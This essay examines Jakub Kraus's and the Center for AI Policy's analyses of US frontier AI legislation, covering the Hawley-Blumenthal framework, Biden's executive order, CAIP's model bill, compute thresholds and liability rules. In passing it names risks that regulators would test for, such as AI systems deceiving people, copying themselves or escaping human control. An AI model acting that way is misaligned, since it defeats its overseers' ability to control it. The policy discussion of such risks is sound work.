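# Jakub Kraus's analyses of US frontier AI legislation and federal proposals

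## Jakub Kraus, the Center for AI Policy and the written record

Jakub Kraus writes about artificial intelligence policy. From 2023 to 2025 he worked at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington nonprofit that lobbied Congress to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. His work there followed the main American attempts at regulation: a 2023 outline for legislation by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, President Biden's executive order of the same year, and California's vetoed bill SB 1047. It also covered the change of policy after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Much of this writing was published in CAIP's voice, so it may not reflect Kraus's own views.

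### Career

Kraus has a bachelor's degree in data science and mathematics from the University of Michigan. According to his staff page at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), he also led a student group called the Michigan AI Safety Initiative, taught online courses on AI safety, and worked as a research assistant at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a similarly named but separate research nonprofit.

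The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) named three team members in its launch announcement, with Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Kraus as chief operating officer. Kraus later became Technical Content Lead, a title that fits his work, which was mostly explanation for people without a technical background. *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, an appeal for money to fund the organization's lobbying, lists the five members of its advocacy team and does not include Kraus.

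After CAIP ran out of money in 2025, Kraus joined Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, through a Tarbell fellowship, which supports journalists who cover AI. He then returned to CAIS as an associate editor, according to his Lawfare author page, *Jakub Kraus*.

### What CAIP was and what it wanted

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Jason Green-Lowe, by then its executive director, described its history in a 2025 fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. CAIP hired its first professional staff in the winter of 2023, much of the volunteer team left soon afterwards, and it did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025. Its early money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants. On its website, CAIP also acknowledged seed funding through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn,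 a founding engineer of Skype, and said that it took no money from companies that design or build AI.

The Center for AI Policy's 501(c)(4) tax status allowed it to campaign openly for particular laws and candidates. It sought to influence Congress, in practice by meeting with the staff who read bills and advise members. Green-Lowe described half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the staffers responsible for AI policy in both chambers, and counted 406 congressional meetings by the time he wrote. He was startled by how many of these staffers had never heard that AI could pose a catastrophic risk to the public.

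Green-Lowe favored working through Congress because federal statutes last. A new president can cancel an old president's order, and Congress can override state laws (preemption), but Congress very rarely repeals its own laws. That is a fair argument for preferring a federal statute once one exists, but it has little bearing on the odds of getting one, and Green-Lowe conceded in the same appeal that almost nothing passed in the 118th Congress (2023–2024). In its request for 2025 funding, CAIP replied that a crisis might come at any time and that Congress would then want text and advice ready.

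CAIP worried most about biological weapons, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and a gradual loss of human control over society. To reduce these dangers, it wanted developers to get government approval before building or releasing dangerous models, and to pay when their models did serious harm. In its launch announcement, CAIP called its general aim a "stop button for AI": a federal authority that would monitor the hardware, license advanced systems and hold emergency powers to shut down frontier development. By 2025 CAIP was emphasizing compulsory audits by private firms, with a small government office checking the auditors' work. Green-Lowe presented this as a more Republican-friendly scheme. The office could still block a model's release if an audit did not satisfy it, so the core demand for government approval remained.

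### The legal and technical terms

Proposals about AI in Washington take several legal forms, and they differ a great deal in how far they bind anyone.

The Hawley-Blumenthal framework, available on Blumenthal's U.S. Senate website, uses short paragraphs of principle under five headings to describe what a law should contain. It has no penalties or dates, and no company could have violated it because it is not itself a law.

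A bill is a proposed law that a legislator has formally introduced. In Congress, it becomes law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. In California, the governor has the president's role.

CAIP announced a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, on 9 April 2024 in a press release that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *RTFB*. A model bill is written in the form of a bill by people outside the legislature, and it has no legal standing until a member introduces it. It commits its drafters to more than a framework does, because they have to choose definitions and powers that opponents can then attack.

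An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies that needs no vote. Later presidents can revise or revoke it and Congress can nullify it, according to *Key Takeaways*, the Bipartisan Policy Center's commentary on Biden's order. Biden issued that order, number 14110, on 30 October 2023. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Congressional Research Service analysts Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions that the order required of over 50 federal entities.

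A licensing rule requires developers to get government approval before building or releasing certain AI models. The senators' wording was somewhat looser. Companies making "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" would have to "register with an independent oversight body" and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. CAIP took this to mean that a company would have to apply for and receive a licence. That reading is reasonable, since the senators also wrote of "companies seeking licenses", but a bill would have had to settle whether the oversight body could refuse a licence, and on what grounds.

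A licensing law also has to define which models it covers. One method is a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set number of computations. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. But engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computation, so a threshold fixed in one year exempts stronger models in the next.

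Unlike licensing, liability applies only after harm occurs, although the prospect of paying damages may change how a company behaves beforehand. The ordinary form of liability is negligence, in which the victim must prove that the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others, called a duty of care, and failed to meet it. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), most states decide whether a company owes the public such a duty by weighing several factors, with results that are hard to predict. A statute could impose the duty directly.

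Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The victim has to show that the defendant's system caused the harm, and care taken beforehand is no defence.

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of the parties a court holds liable. Suppose a court holds both an AI developer and a hacker liable for $10 million of damage, and the hacker has no money. The victim can collect the whole $10 million from the developer, who must then try to recover the hacker's share from him. The rule applies only after the court has found the developer liable on some other ground, such as negligence or strict liability.

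The phrase "private right of action" also recurs in these proposals. It means that injured people can sue for themselves instead of waiting for a government agency to bring a case.

### What Kraus produced

The staff page lists ten items under Kraus's name: six briefings for congressional staff, two opinion pieces, an explainer and a policy essay. It leaves out the newsletter and the podcast, which made up most of his output by volume.

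The policy essay, *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, is dated 24 October 2023, six days before Biden signed his order. It argues for five parts of the senators' outline, including licensing and liability, and deals with legislation more directly than the other nine items. One of the opinion pieces, dated 24 January 2025, covers Biden's last measures on AI and the questions they left for Trump.

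The other two written items are about the technology, but they have some bearing on the law. The explainer, from March 2024, describes how increasingly advanced AI systems develop new kinds of abilities. If developers did not foresee those abilities, there is more reason to test a model before release. The second opinion piece, from September 2024, is about OpenAI's o1 model and the techniques that raise a model's performance after the main training phase. Such gains complicate any rule that measures danger by counting training computations.

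The briefings ran from January 2024 to March 2025 and covered Biden's order, elections, the workforce, privacy, education and cybersecurity. Green-Lowe acknowledged that their main purpose was to meet staffers who would not otherwise have known CAIP existed, which explains the range of subjects. Only the first, described in the Center for AI Policy's *January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future* (2024), dealt directly with federal rules for AI. Four outside panellists discussed what Biden's order did and what it left to Congress. They were a fairly mixed group politically, from the Center for a New American Security, the Foundation for American Innovation, Public Knowledge and the AI Policy Institute.

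The newsletter is the fullest source on legislation because it followed events as they happened. It began in December 2023 as "3-Shot Learning", apparently a pun on the machine-learning term for learning a task from a few examples, since each issue covered three stories. Under its later name, *AI Policy Weekly*, it ran to 77 numbered issues and had more than 2,000 followers. Reletter's directory lists 78 posts; the extra one, sent after CAIP had wound down, recommended another newsletter.

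In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the final numbered issue, Kraus dropped the usual format to review three trends: AI capabilities, spending on chips and data centres, and what Congress had and had not passed. The third part lists a few enacted laws beside eight bipartisan bills that CAIP had publicly endorsed but that had not passed. In that order, the three parts form an argument that capabilities had grown quickly, spending on hardware would push them further, and Congress had not finished preparing.

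The podcast had 17 episodes, the last released in June 2025. Kraus opened *Nick Whitaker on AI Policy Principles* by telling listeners that the show would "zoom into the strategic landscape of AI" and draw out the implications for US policy. Many episodes were about forecasting, economics or technical safety research, but a few dealt with legislation. In the sixth, the Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe on Legal Liability for AI Harms* (2024), Green-Lowe, who was Kraus's director, discussed who is legally liable when AI causes harm. Later, in *Center for AI Policy Podcast*, Kraus interviewed Ellen P. Goodman about federal work on AI accountability and Michael K. Cohen about regulating advanced artificial agents. The conversation with Cohen also covered SB 1047. Whitaker, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, discussed principles for AI policy and export controls. Kraus and Green-Lowe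 were also guests on *The Center for AI Policy talks government regulation*, an episode of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy.

### Which views are his

The last newsletter gives the clearest evidence of Kraus's authorship. It ends with the line "This edition was authored by Jakub Kraus" and describes him as the primary author of the series. Others may have contributed to earlier issues, but this is good evidence that he chose the stories and wrote most of the text. He was still writing for his employer, however. The final issue introduces its three trends as ones that "encapsulate core beliefs informing CAIP's perspective on AI", and the bills it lists are ones that CAIP endorsed. Nothing in the issue suggests that Kraus disagreed, but it doesn't show whether he would have ranked the bills the same way on his own.

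The 2023 essay is harder to attribute. Its text has no byline and uses "we" and "CAIP" throughout ("CAIP endorses", "CAIP recommends"). The staff page links it to Kraus, but this is weak evidence of sole authorship, because the same list includes the January 2024 briefing, which Green-Lowe moderated and which did not have Kraus on the panel. Kraus may only have organised the listed briefings or written them up. Listing an essay more naturally suggests authorship, but several people would normally work on a draft that commits an organisation to positions on licensing and damages.

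Another reason for care is that some of the essay's most specific proposals concern tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and Kraus trained in data science and mathematics. Green-Lowe has a Harvard law degree and more than a decade's experience as a product safety litigator and nonprofit compliance counsellor, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe*. The liability passages may owe something to him, but this is a guess from the two men's backgrounds. Kraus could equally have learned the law for the essay, as policy writers often do.

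CAIP's official statements express the views of CAIP and of the person quoted, who was usually Green-Lowe. Green-Lowe described the 2024 model bill as "a safety net for the digital age", and he later wrote that he had been responsible for drafting and editing CAIP's model legislation. Podcast guests' opinions are their own. Kraus chose the guests and asked the questions, which shows what he thought was worth discussing but not much about his own views.

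It is fair to credit Kraus by name with what he signed and to treat the newsletter as substantially his. The 2023 essay is best described as a statement of CAIP's position that CAIP credited to Kraus. This distinction matters most for the essay's boldest proposal, strict liability for developers whose models cause more than $100 million in damage, which CAIP proposed in its own name.

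## 2023: The case for licensing and liability in the Hawley-Blumenthal framework

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published their framework in September 2023, when Congress had several competing plans for AI and had not agreed on any of them. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had offered five broad principles and a series of closed-door forums with experts. A group of House members wanted a 20-member commission to study the question first. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, compared the plans that autumn and noted that Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed specific policies, while Schumer had offered guiding principles. The two senators said they would turn the framework into legislation by the end of the year, but they did not introduce their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act until 2025.

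CAIP published *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* on 24 October, and much of the essay is advice on what the senators' bill should contain. The staff page credits the essay to Kraus, but its positions are CAIP's. CAIP endorsed five provisions. Licences, safety practices and a monitoring body come from the framework's opening paragraph on licensing, and the other two are liability and controls on the spread of AI technology. CAIP passed over the senators' sections on transparency and on protecting consumers and children, which fits its focus on catastrophes.

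### Which models would need a licence

The senators wanted to license both general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as face recognition, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). CAIP addressed only the general-purpose models, on the grounds that their abilities are hard to foresee. It said that existing models could already help scale up targeted email fraud and give non-experts some help towards causing a pandemic, and that the leading companies struggled to predict when further abilities would appear.

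The Center for AI Policy proposed classifying a system as high-risk if it met any one of several thresholds, and wanted the oversight body to adjust them as training methods became more efficient. It pointed to "effective compute", a measure Anthropic used in its voluntary safety policy.

Effective compute is the number of training operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. A commenter on the Center for AI Policy's launch post gave an example in which efficiency doubles every year, so that it grows about a thousandfold in ten years (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would then match one that needed 10²⁷ at the start, but a legal threshold fixed at 10²⁷ would not cover it. The commenter suggested halving the threshold each year.

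Later evidence supports CAIP on this point. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a later California law, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says that this threshold alone can miss capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The largest Claude models may have exceeded it, as one commenter replying to backslashN guessed. A 10²⁶ rule might therefore catch Anthropic's biggest models and miss others nearly as able.

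CAIP's remedy is harder to apply than its description of the problem suggests, because a regulator has to know the efficiency multiplier. Labs usually keep their training figures secret, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, no single adjustment would work for the whole industry. A regulator would need each developer's private records, including those of developers that claim to be under the threshold.

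The simpler fix is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家, even though McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most. The venture capitalist David Sacks objected that a draft bill with that threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. Both men have a point. As costs fall, more developers will cross any fixed threshold, and some of their models will be far behind the frontier by then.

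The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, would drop these proxies and have a federal agency define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities, with regular updates. That definition is closer to the law's purpose. However, CAIP wanted developers to apply before they started building a model, when its capabilities can't yet be measured. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that compute thresholds tend to become outdated but defends them as a way to keep rules narrow. Compute thresholds seem most useful as a first filter to decide who must talk to the regulator. What happens next would then depend on tests of the finished model.

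CAIP also wanted a "fast-track" form for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as AI for autonomous transportation, demand forecasting and fraud detection. Self-driving software can kill people, and the senators might well have counted it as a high-risk use. The essay gives no reason for including it beyond the absence of catastrophic risk, but presumably CAIP thought that a crash has a limited death toll and that other agencies already regulate cars.

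### What the licensor would examine

The framework made a licence conditional on safety practices such as testing before deployment. CAIP wanted the government to require these practices because it expected that AI could pose catastrophic risks within 3 to 10 years, through deliberate misuse, systems that escape control, or unforeseen events. Methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, already existed, but companies were free to skip them.

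Six days earlier, in a comment to the National AI Advisory Committee, Larsen (2023), then CAIP's executive director, had argued against relying on voluntary standards. He said that some companies would never adopt them and that the rest had a financial incentive to keep scaling up even when the risks were severe. He wanted the regulator to grant a licence only if a company's planned precautions were adequate for the risks it expected.

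The essay adds three subjects for the licensor to examine:

- **Technical safeguards.** The licensor would ask which engineering methods make the model safer, how well they work and where they fail. CAIP quoted OpenAI's own admission that its methods for keeping models under control would not scale to superintelligence.
- **Information security.** The developer would explain which parts of the model it meant to share, with whom, and how it would keep everyone else out. CAIP suggested borrowing questions from a letter that Hawley and Blumenthal had sent to Meta after one of its models leaked online.
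- **Dangerous capabilities.** The developer would report on how well the model could write malware, design biological weapons, copy itself or deceive people, and on how it had looked for these abilities.

These are sensible questions, but CAIP did not say which answers should lead to a refusal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made a related point about the framework, arguing that the government has to define the harms it wants AI developers to prevent before it can license them. CSET offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point. But past incidents are a poor guide to the disasters that worried CAIP most, since none of those had happened.

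### Watching chips and limiting their spread

The senators' oversight body would also monitor technical developments and the economic effects of AI, work that CAIP compared to installing smoke alarms. CAIP wanted the body to exchange information with foreign counterparts, such as Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, and to track the most powerful AI chips, an idea it took from the research organisation RAND. Anyone who traded such chips would have to report the transfer. The best ones cost tens of thousands of dollars each and companies were buying them by the thousand, so a registry would show the government who could train a leading model. Larsen wanted the registry to record each chip's location, owner and use, and the size of its cluster.

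Chips were also central to the provision on proliferation. The senators proposed export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. CAIP supported this partly for the usual national security reasons, and partly because it thought a concentrated industry could slow down more easily. If breakthroughs stayed in the United States, the leading laboratories could discuss dangers openly and cooperate without fearing a foreign rival would overtake them. CAIP asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, and for strict information security at the laboratories.

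The essay also called for diplomacy, including a new "Global AI Security Forum" led by the United States. This is somewhat in tension with the export controls, since the government would be seeking China's cooperation while cutting off its access to chips. Larsen's comment addresses this tension more clearly than the essay does. He wanted an international agreement to hold back smarter-than-human AI until adequate safety methods existed, with hardware controls aimed at countries that refused to cooperate.

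More efficient training weakens both chip measures. backslashN concluded this about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, arguing that a smaller, unmonitored cluster becomes more dangerous if a frontier model needs less computation than people had assumed. One fair reply was that this depends on how much computation the truly dangerous abilities require. A registry would still find the largest projects, which probably reach new abilities first, but it would do less about followers, who can train a similar model a year or two later on fewer chips.

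### Who pays when a model does harm

The senators wanted injured people and the oversight body to be able to sue AI companies over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other "cognizable harms", meaning harms that a court will recognise. They also wanted Congress to make clear that AI falls outside Section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *Oversight of AI* that the right to sue could bring a spate of lawsuits.

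CAIP welcomed the prospect of lawsuits because it expected the threat of damages to push companies to do safety research. It also cited a poll in which 73% of voters wanted AI companies to be liable for harms from their technologies and 11% did not. The poll is good evidence that the public supports liability in general, but it has no bearing on the choice between kinds of liability, which was the subject of CAIP's three proposals.

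One was an explicit duty of care, which would spare victims from having to establish the duty state by state, though they would still have to prove carelessness. The essay says that developers must be careful, "and that if they do harm the public, they must pay damages". Read literally, this would make developers pay even for harm they caused without being careless, and CAIP's separate proposal for strict liability would be redundant. CAIP presumably meant only careless harm.

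A hypothetical case illustrates the other two proposals, joint and several liability and strict liability. Suppose a criminal with no money uses an AI model to cause $150 million of damage, and the developer had negligently left out an obvious safeguard. A court finds the criminal 80% at fault and the developer 20%.

Under proportionate liability, each party pays only for its share of the fault, so the developer owes $30 million and the victims never receive the other $120 million. Under joint and several liability, which CAIP endorsed, the victims can collect the full $150 million from the developer.

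If the victims cannot prove negligence, either because the developer was careful or because no one can establish what careful developers do, the developer owes nothing under either of those rules. CAIP's third proposal, strict liability above $100 million in tangible damages (such as death, injury or damage to property), would make the developer liable without proof of negligence. If joint and several liability applies to strict claims too, the developer owes $150 million.

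At $90 million the strict rule does not apply, and everything depends on proof of negligence again.

| Total harm | Can the victims prove negligence? | Developer owes: negligence, proportionate | Developer owes: negligence, joint and several | Developer owes: with CAIP's strict liability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Yes | $30 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| $150 million | No | $0 | $0 | $150 million |
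| $90 million | Yes | $18 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| $90 million | No | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A careful developer would therefore owe nothing for $99 million of harm but would owe the full amount for $101 million. Lawyers would fight hard over the size of losses near the threshold, and over which losses to count. The essay refers to developers "whose models cause" the damage without specifying whether the damage must come from a single incident or can be added up across every incident involving the model. If it can be added up, a popular model could cross the threshold through thousands of small accidents.

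CAIP's $100 million damage trigger is low by later standards. US frontier AI bills now generally define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Whether large damage shows carelessness

The weaker of CAIP's two arguments for strict liability is that if a system causes more than $100 million of damage, "it is fair to assume that the developer was careless." The size of a loss depends on many things besides the developer's care. If two developers take identical precautions but one has a hundred times as many users, its model will probably do far more damage. A criminal can also do great harm with a product whose maker took every reasonable precaution.

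Even where the inference is sound, it supports a milder rule than the one CAIP proposed. A court could presume carelessness after a large loss but let the developer rebut this with its test records, which strict liability does not allow.

CAIP's better argument for strict liability is that courts could have no reliable way to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. In most negligence cases, courts compare the defendant's conduct with accepted professional practice. CAIP said AI changes so quickly that any specific standard of care could be obsolete within a few years. Under strict liability, courts would not have to judge whether a developer was careful.

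Another defence of strict liability, familiar from the economics of law, does not depend on the developer being at fault. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, for an expected cost of $5 million. A new test would cost $2 million and halve the risk, saving $2.5 million on average, so it is worth running. Under negligence, though, a developer can skip the test without being liable if no court yet expects it. Under strict liability, the developer bears the whole expected cost, so it has a reason to run the test and to invent better ones. This suits AI because the developer knows much more than any judge about what might reduce the risk. The drawback is that developers may hold back useful models, because they would pay for all of the harm while customers and the public enjoyed much of the benefit.

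The case for liability assumes that the developer can pay damages. Suppose a company worth $1 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company can lose only the $1 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It would refuse to spend $50 million to eliminate the risk, even though doing so would prevent ten times that much expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the policy limit. Damages would be useless in the extinction scenarios that CAIP mentioned, because no one would be left to claim or pay them.

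Licensing can fill much of this gap because it applies before the harm and does not depend on the company's ability to pay damages. This is the strongest reason for CAIP to want both. But a licensor has to recognise a danger to refuse a licence, whereas strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for dangers the government has missed. And if no specific standard of care lasts more than a few years, as CAIP argued, the licensor's standards won't either. An agency can revise its rules faster than courts build up precedents, but it would have to keep revising them.

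### The objections to licensing

Licensing tends to favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over more revenue. CAIP cited praise from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in support of the framework, but a sceptic could take that praise as a sign that big companies expected to cope well with licences. One commenter on the launch post predicted that OpenAI would pay the fines while small developers stopped work and waited for permission. The framework on the U.S. Senate site partly addresses this worry with conflict-of-interest rules meant to stop companies from capturing the regulator.

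CAIP replied that only a few laboratories, and people working with their models, would need licences. In 2023 this was a decent answer to concerns about new competitors. Larsen put the cost of a large training run at $100 million, so applying for a licence would have added little to the cost of entering the market. The answer weakens as training gets cheaper, which is the basis of Sacks's complaint about startups.

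The sharpest exchange was over the burden on open models, which anyone can download and modify. One threshold in the launch proposal was a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9%. A critic found 3,276 models with "Llama-2" in their names on the sharing site Hugging Face, and argued that the government would have to review each one. Others pointed out that a threshold based on the amount of training data would cover almost every recent language model.

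The Center for AI Policy dropped the data threshold in response and said the other thresholds would probably change too. A member of its team, giving personal opinions, promised to exempt existing open models and described a tiered plan in which developers of less capable systems would only have to report to the government. He also explained that the definition set which models the agency would have authority over, and that the agency would restrict far fewer. These were real concessions, but he made none on future open models at the frontier, because he thought releasing them was dangerous and wanted to prevent it. The policy was meant to burden those models, and whether the burden is justified depends on how dangerous they are. Most of the critics in the thread thought the danger was small.

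The remaining objection is that the government might do the job badly. One commenter warned that an agency with thousands of applications would either obstruct everyone or approve everything without review. Another feared that its rules would be years out of date, forcing developers to use old safety methods when better ones existed. The fast track and the tiers would reduce the number of applications, but they would not supply the agency with experts or with tests good enough to justify a refusal.

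That problem has outlasted the framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal scheme, concluded that most of what the scheme needed to function did not yet exist, including measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments. A licensor in 2023 would have had even less to work with. It could have asked CAIP's questions about malware and biological weapons, but it would have depended largely on the developers to interpret the answers.

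## 2024: The Biden executive order, a model federal bill and California's SB 1047

### Reporting under the executive order

The first federal rules for frontier models, in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), only required companies to share information. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if safeguards prevented users from accessing these abilities.

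A developer had to describe its current and planned training runs, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and explain how it protected the runs and the weights. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, including any on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. In its 2023 essay, CAIP had proposed that a licensor ask about much the same things.

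Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a 10²⁶ training run takes a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so the rule covered sites that could train a reportable model in weeks.

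Biden needed no new statute for this because he relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. By 29 January 2024, agencies had used the Act to require reports from developers, according to Orrick's *White House provides three-month update on its AI executive order* (2024).

Reporting is much weaker than licensing. If a company's tests showed that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company would have to send Commerce the results, but the reporting rule would not let Commerce forbid the release. Officials would have some warning, and could try persuasion or look for another legal power. The order also called for the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that pose chemical, biological or nuclear risks, so the White House apparently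 did not think reporting was enough. The order lacked the permanence Green-Lowe wanted from a statute, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to Stanford HAI's tracker.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held its House briefing on the order on 9 January 2024, almost three weeks before the deadline for the reporting rules. The staff page credits the event to Kraus, but the published takeaways are written on behalf of CAIP. In them, CAIP recommends that policymakers consider compute thresholds like the order's and calls for legislation to go further. CAIP also cited figures showing that 69% of voters supported the order and 75% wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, though neither figure measures support for licensing.

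Two of the panellists worried about whether the government could cope. Samuel Hammond expected AI to greatly increase the amount of work institutions have to process. Elise Phillips said government staff burn out and that agencies need better pay and conditions to keep them. This would be a bigger problem for a licensing agency than for Commerce, because a licensing agency has to judge what companies send it.

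Kraus had started his newsletter the month before the briefing. In the final issue, he returned to a remark from the fourth by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "Incentives are superpowers; set them carefully." Kraus said it underscored a longstanding belief that the most powerful AI companies need better incentives to prevent catastrophes. That belief fits CAIP's case for liability, but Kraus was not assessing Biden's order.

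### CAIP's model bill

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which CAIP announced in April 2024, would have required permission as well as reports. Green-Lowe was responsible for drafting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed the bill section by section. He shares CAIP's worry about catastrophic risk, so his criticisms are mostly about whether the bill would work.

The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sort AI systems into four tiers:

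- Low-concern systems, at first those trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, would face no restrictions.
- Medium-concern systems, at or above that threshold, would need a registered training plan and monthly tests. A developer would have to stop training and report if the system scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks.
- High-concern systems, which have a capability that could pose major security risks or are at or very near the frontier, would need permits.
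- Extremely high-concern systems would face stricter rules. The agency would have 12 months to define them and 30 months to set the conditions for deploying them.

In its 2023 essay, CAIP had proposed classifying a system as high-risk if it met any one of several thresholds. The tiers are an improvement because computation mainly determines who is watched, and capabilities then determine who needs a permit. However, the threshold for medium concern was one hundredth of the order's 10²⁶, and Mowshowitz thought it should have been higher.

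A high-concern system would need separate permits for its hardware, its training, possession of its weights and its deployment. Three randomly chosen human "AI Judges" would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The decisions could take up to 240 days if a developer applied for the four permits one after another, though developers could presumably overlap some applications. A company that substantially changed its model every few months would be applying almost constantly. Developers of specialised products, such as weather forecasting tools, would fill in a form of less than two pages.

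The panels would score each application. For a training permit, they would consider the maximum computing budget, the developer's theory of what abilities the system would gain, and the developer's plan for halting if that theory proved wrong. The model bill went further than the 2023 essay by creating a procedure for refusing applications, but it still let the agency set the passing score.

Mowshowitz wanted more fixed requirements, so that a company could know whether it would qualify before spending money. He warned that officials could use one scoring factor, the applicant's reputation, to exclude newcomers or people they disliked, such as Elon Musk. He also conceded that determined companies would game any purely technical rules. CAIP chose to give officials discretion, which makes the scheme harder to evade but increases the risk that they will abuse it.

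Mowshowitz also objected to the appeals process. A company could appeal a refusal to a board and then to court, which protects applicants from wrongful refusals. He thought approving a dangerous model was the worse mistake, and that the bill gave companies too many chances to get one approved. That follows if the danger is as great as he and CAIP believed. But if an agency could end a company's main project without any appeal, the scheme would have been even more exposed to the charge by Will Duffield of the Cato Institute that it was an unconstitutional "prior restraint".

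Developers would have struggled to get permits for open models. The panels would consider whether the developer could trace how people used the system, prevent dangerous modifications and shut it down if necessary, which nobody can do once the weights are public. The bill also required the agency to weigh the benefits of openness and to make no automatic decisions. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, since by his count an open model would fail five of the eight original deployment considerations. He favoured that result for dangerous models but thought the bill should have been explicit about it.

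### Liability and emergency powers in the bill

The bill's liability rules included everything the 2023 essay had asked for: a duty of care, joint and several liability, and strict liability. Victims and the government could both sue, and courts could award punitive damages. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that their model was open source or that its misalignment was unforeseeable. Mowshowitz supported liability in principle but suspected this went too far. His account does not mention the essay's $100 million trigger for strict liability.

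The bill had an exception for "bona fide error", meaning an honest mistake. Under other federal laws, such as the debt collection law, a company using this defence must show that it kept reasonable procedures to avoid the mistake. If CAIP's exception worked the same way, a developer could escape liability by proving it had been careful. This would be close to presuming that the developer was careless unless it proved otherwise, which is fairer than pure strict liability. But courts would again have to decide what careful AI development looks like, which CAIP had said they could not reliably do.

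The permit rules also let the agency require insurance, which partly solves the problem of developers who can't pay damages. On 29 May 2024, seven weeks after the bill was announced, Kraus released his podcast episode with Green-Lowe on liability, including policies that might improve or clarify the law.

CAIP's launch proposal had included emergency powers, but they were not among the five provisions its 2023 essay endorsed. Under the model bill, the president could declare an AI-related emergency for up to a year, and a longer one would need Congress's approval. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt all frontier development. Defying an emergency order could bring 10 to 25 years in prison, as could training a system after the agency had refused a permit. Someone who trained a system without ever applying for a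 permit would commit only a misdemeanour. Mowshowitz noticed that this creates a poor incentive, because a developer expecting a refusal would be safer not applying.

He defended the emergency powers by arguing that a president facing an imminent threat from an AI system would have to act before Congress could pass a law. This is a good argument for a power to stop a particular system, but it is less clear why the same declaration should allow a general moratorium of up to a year.

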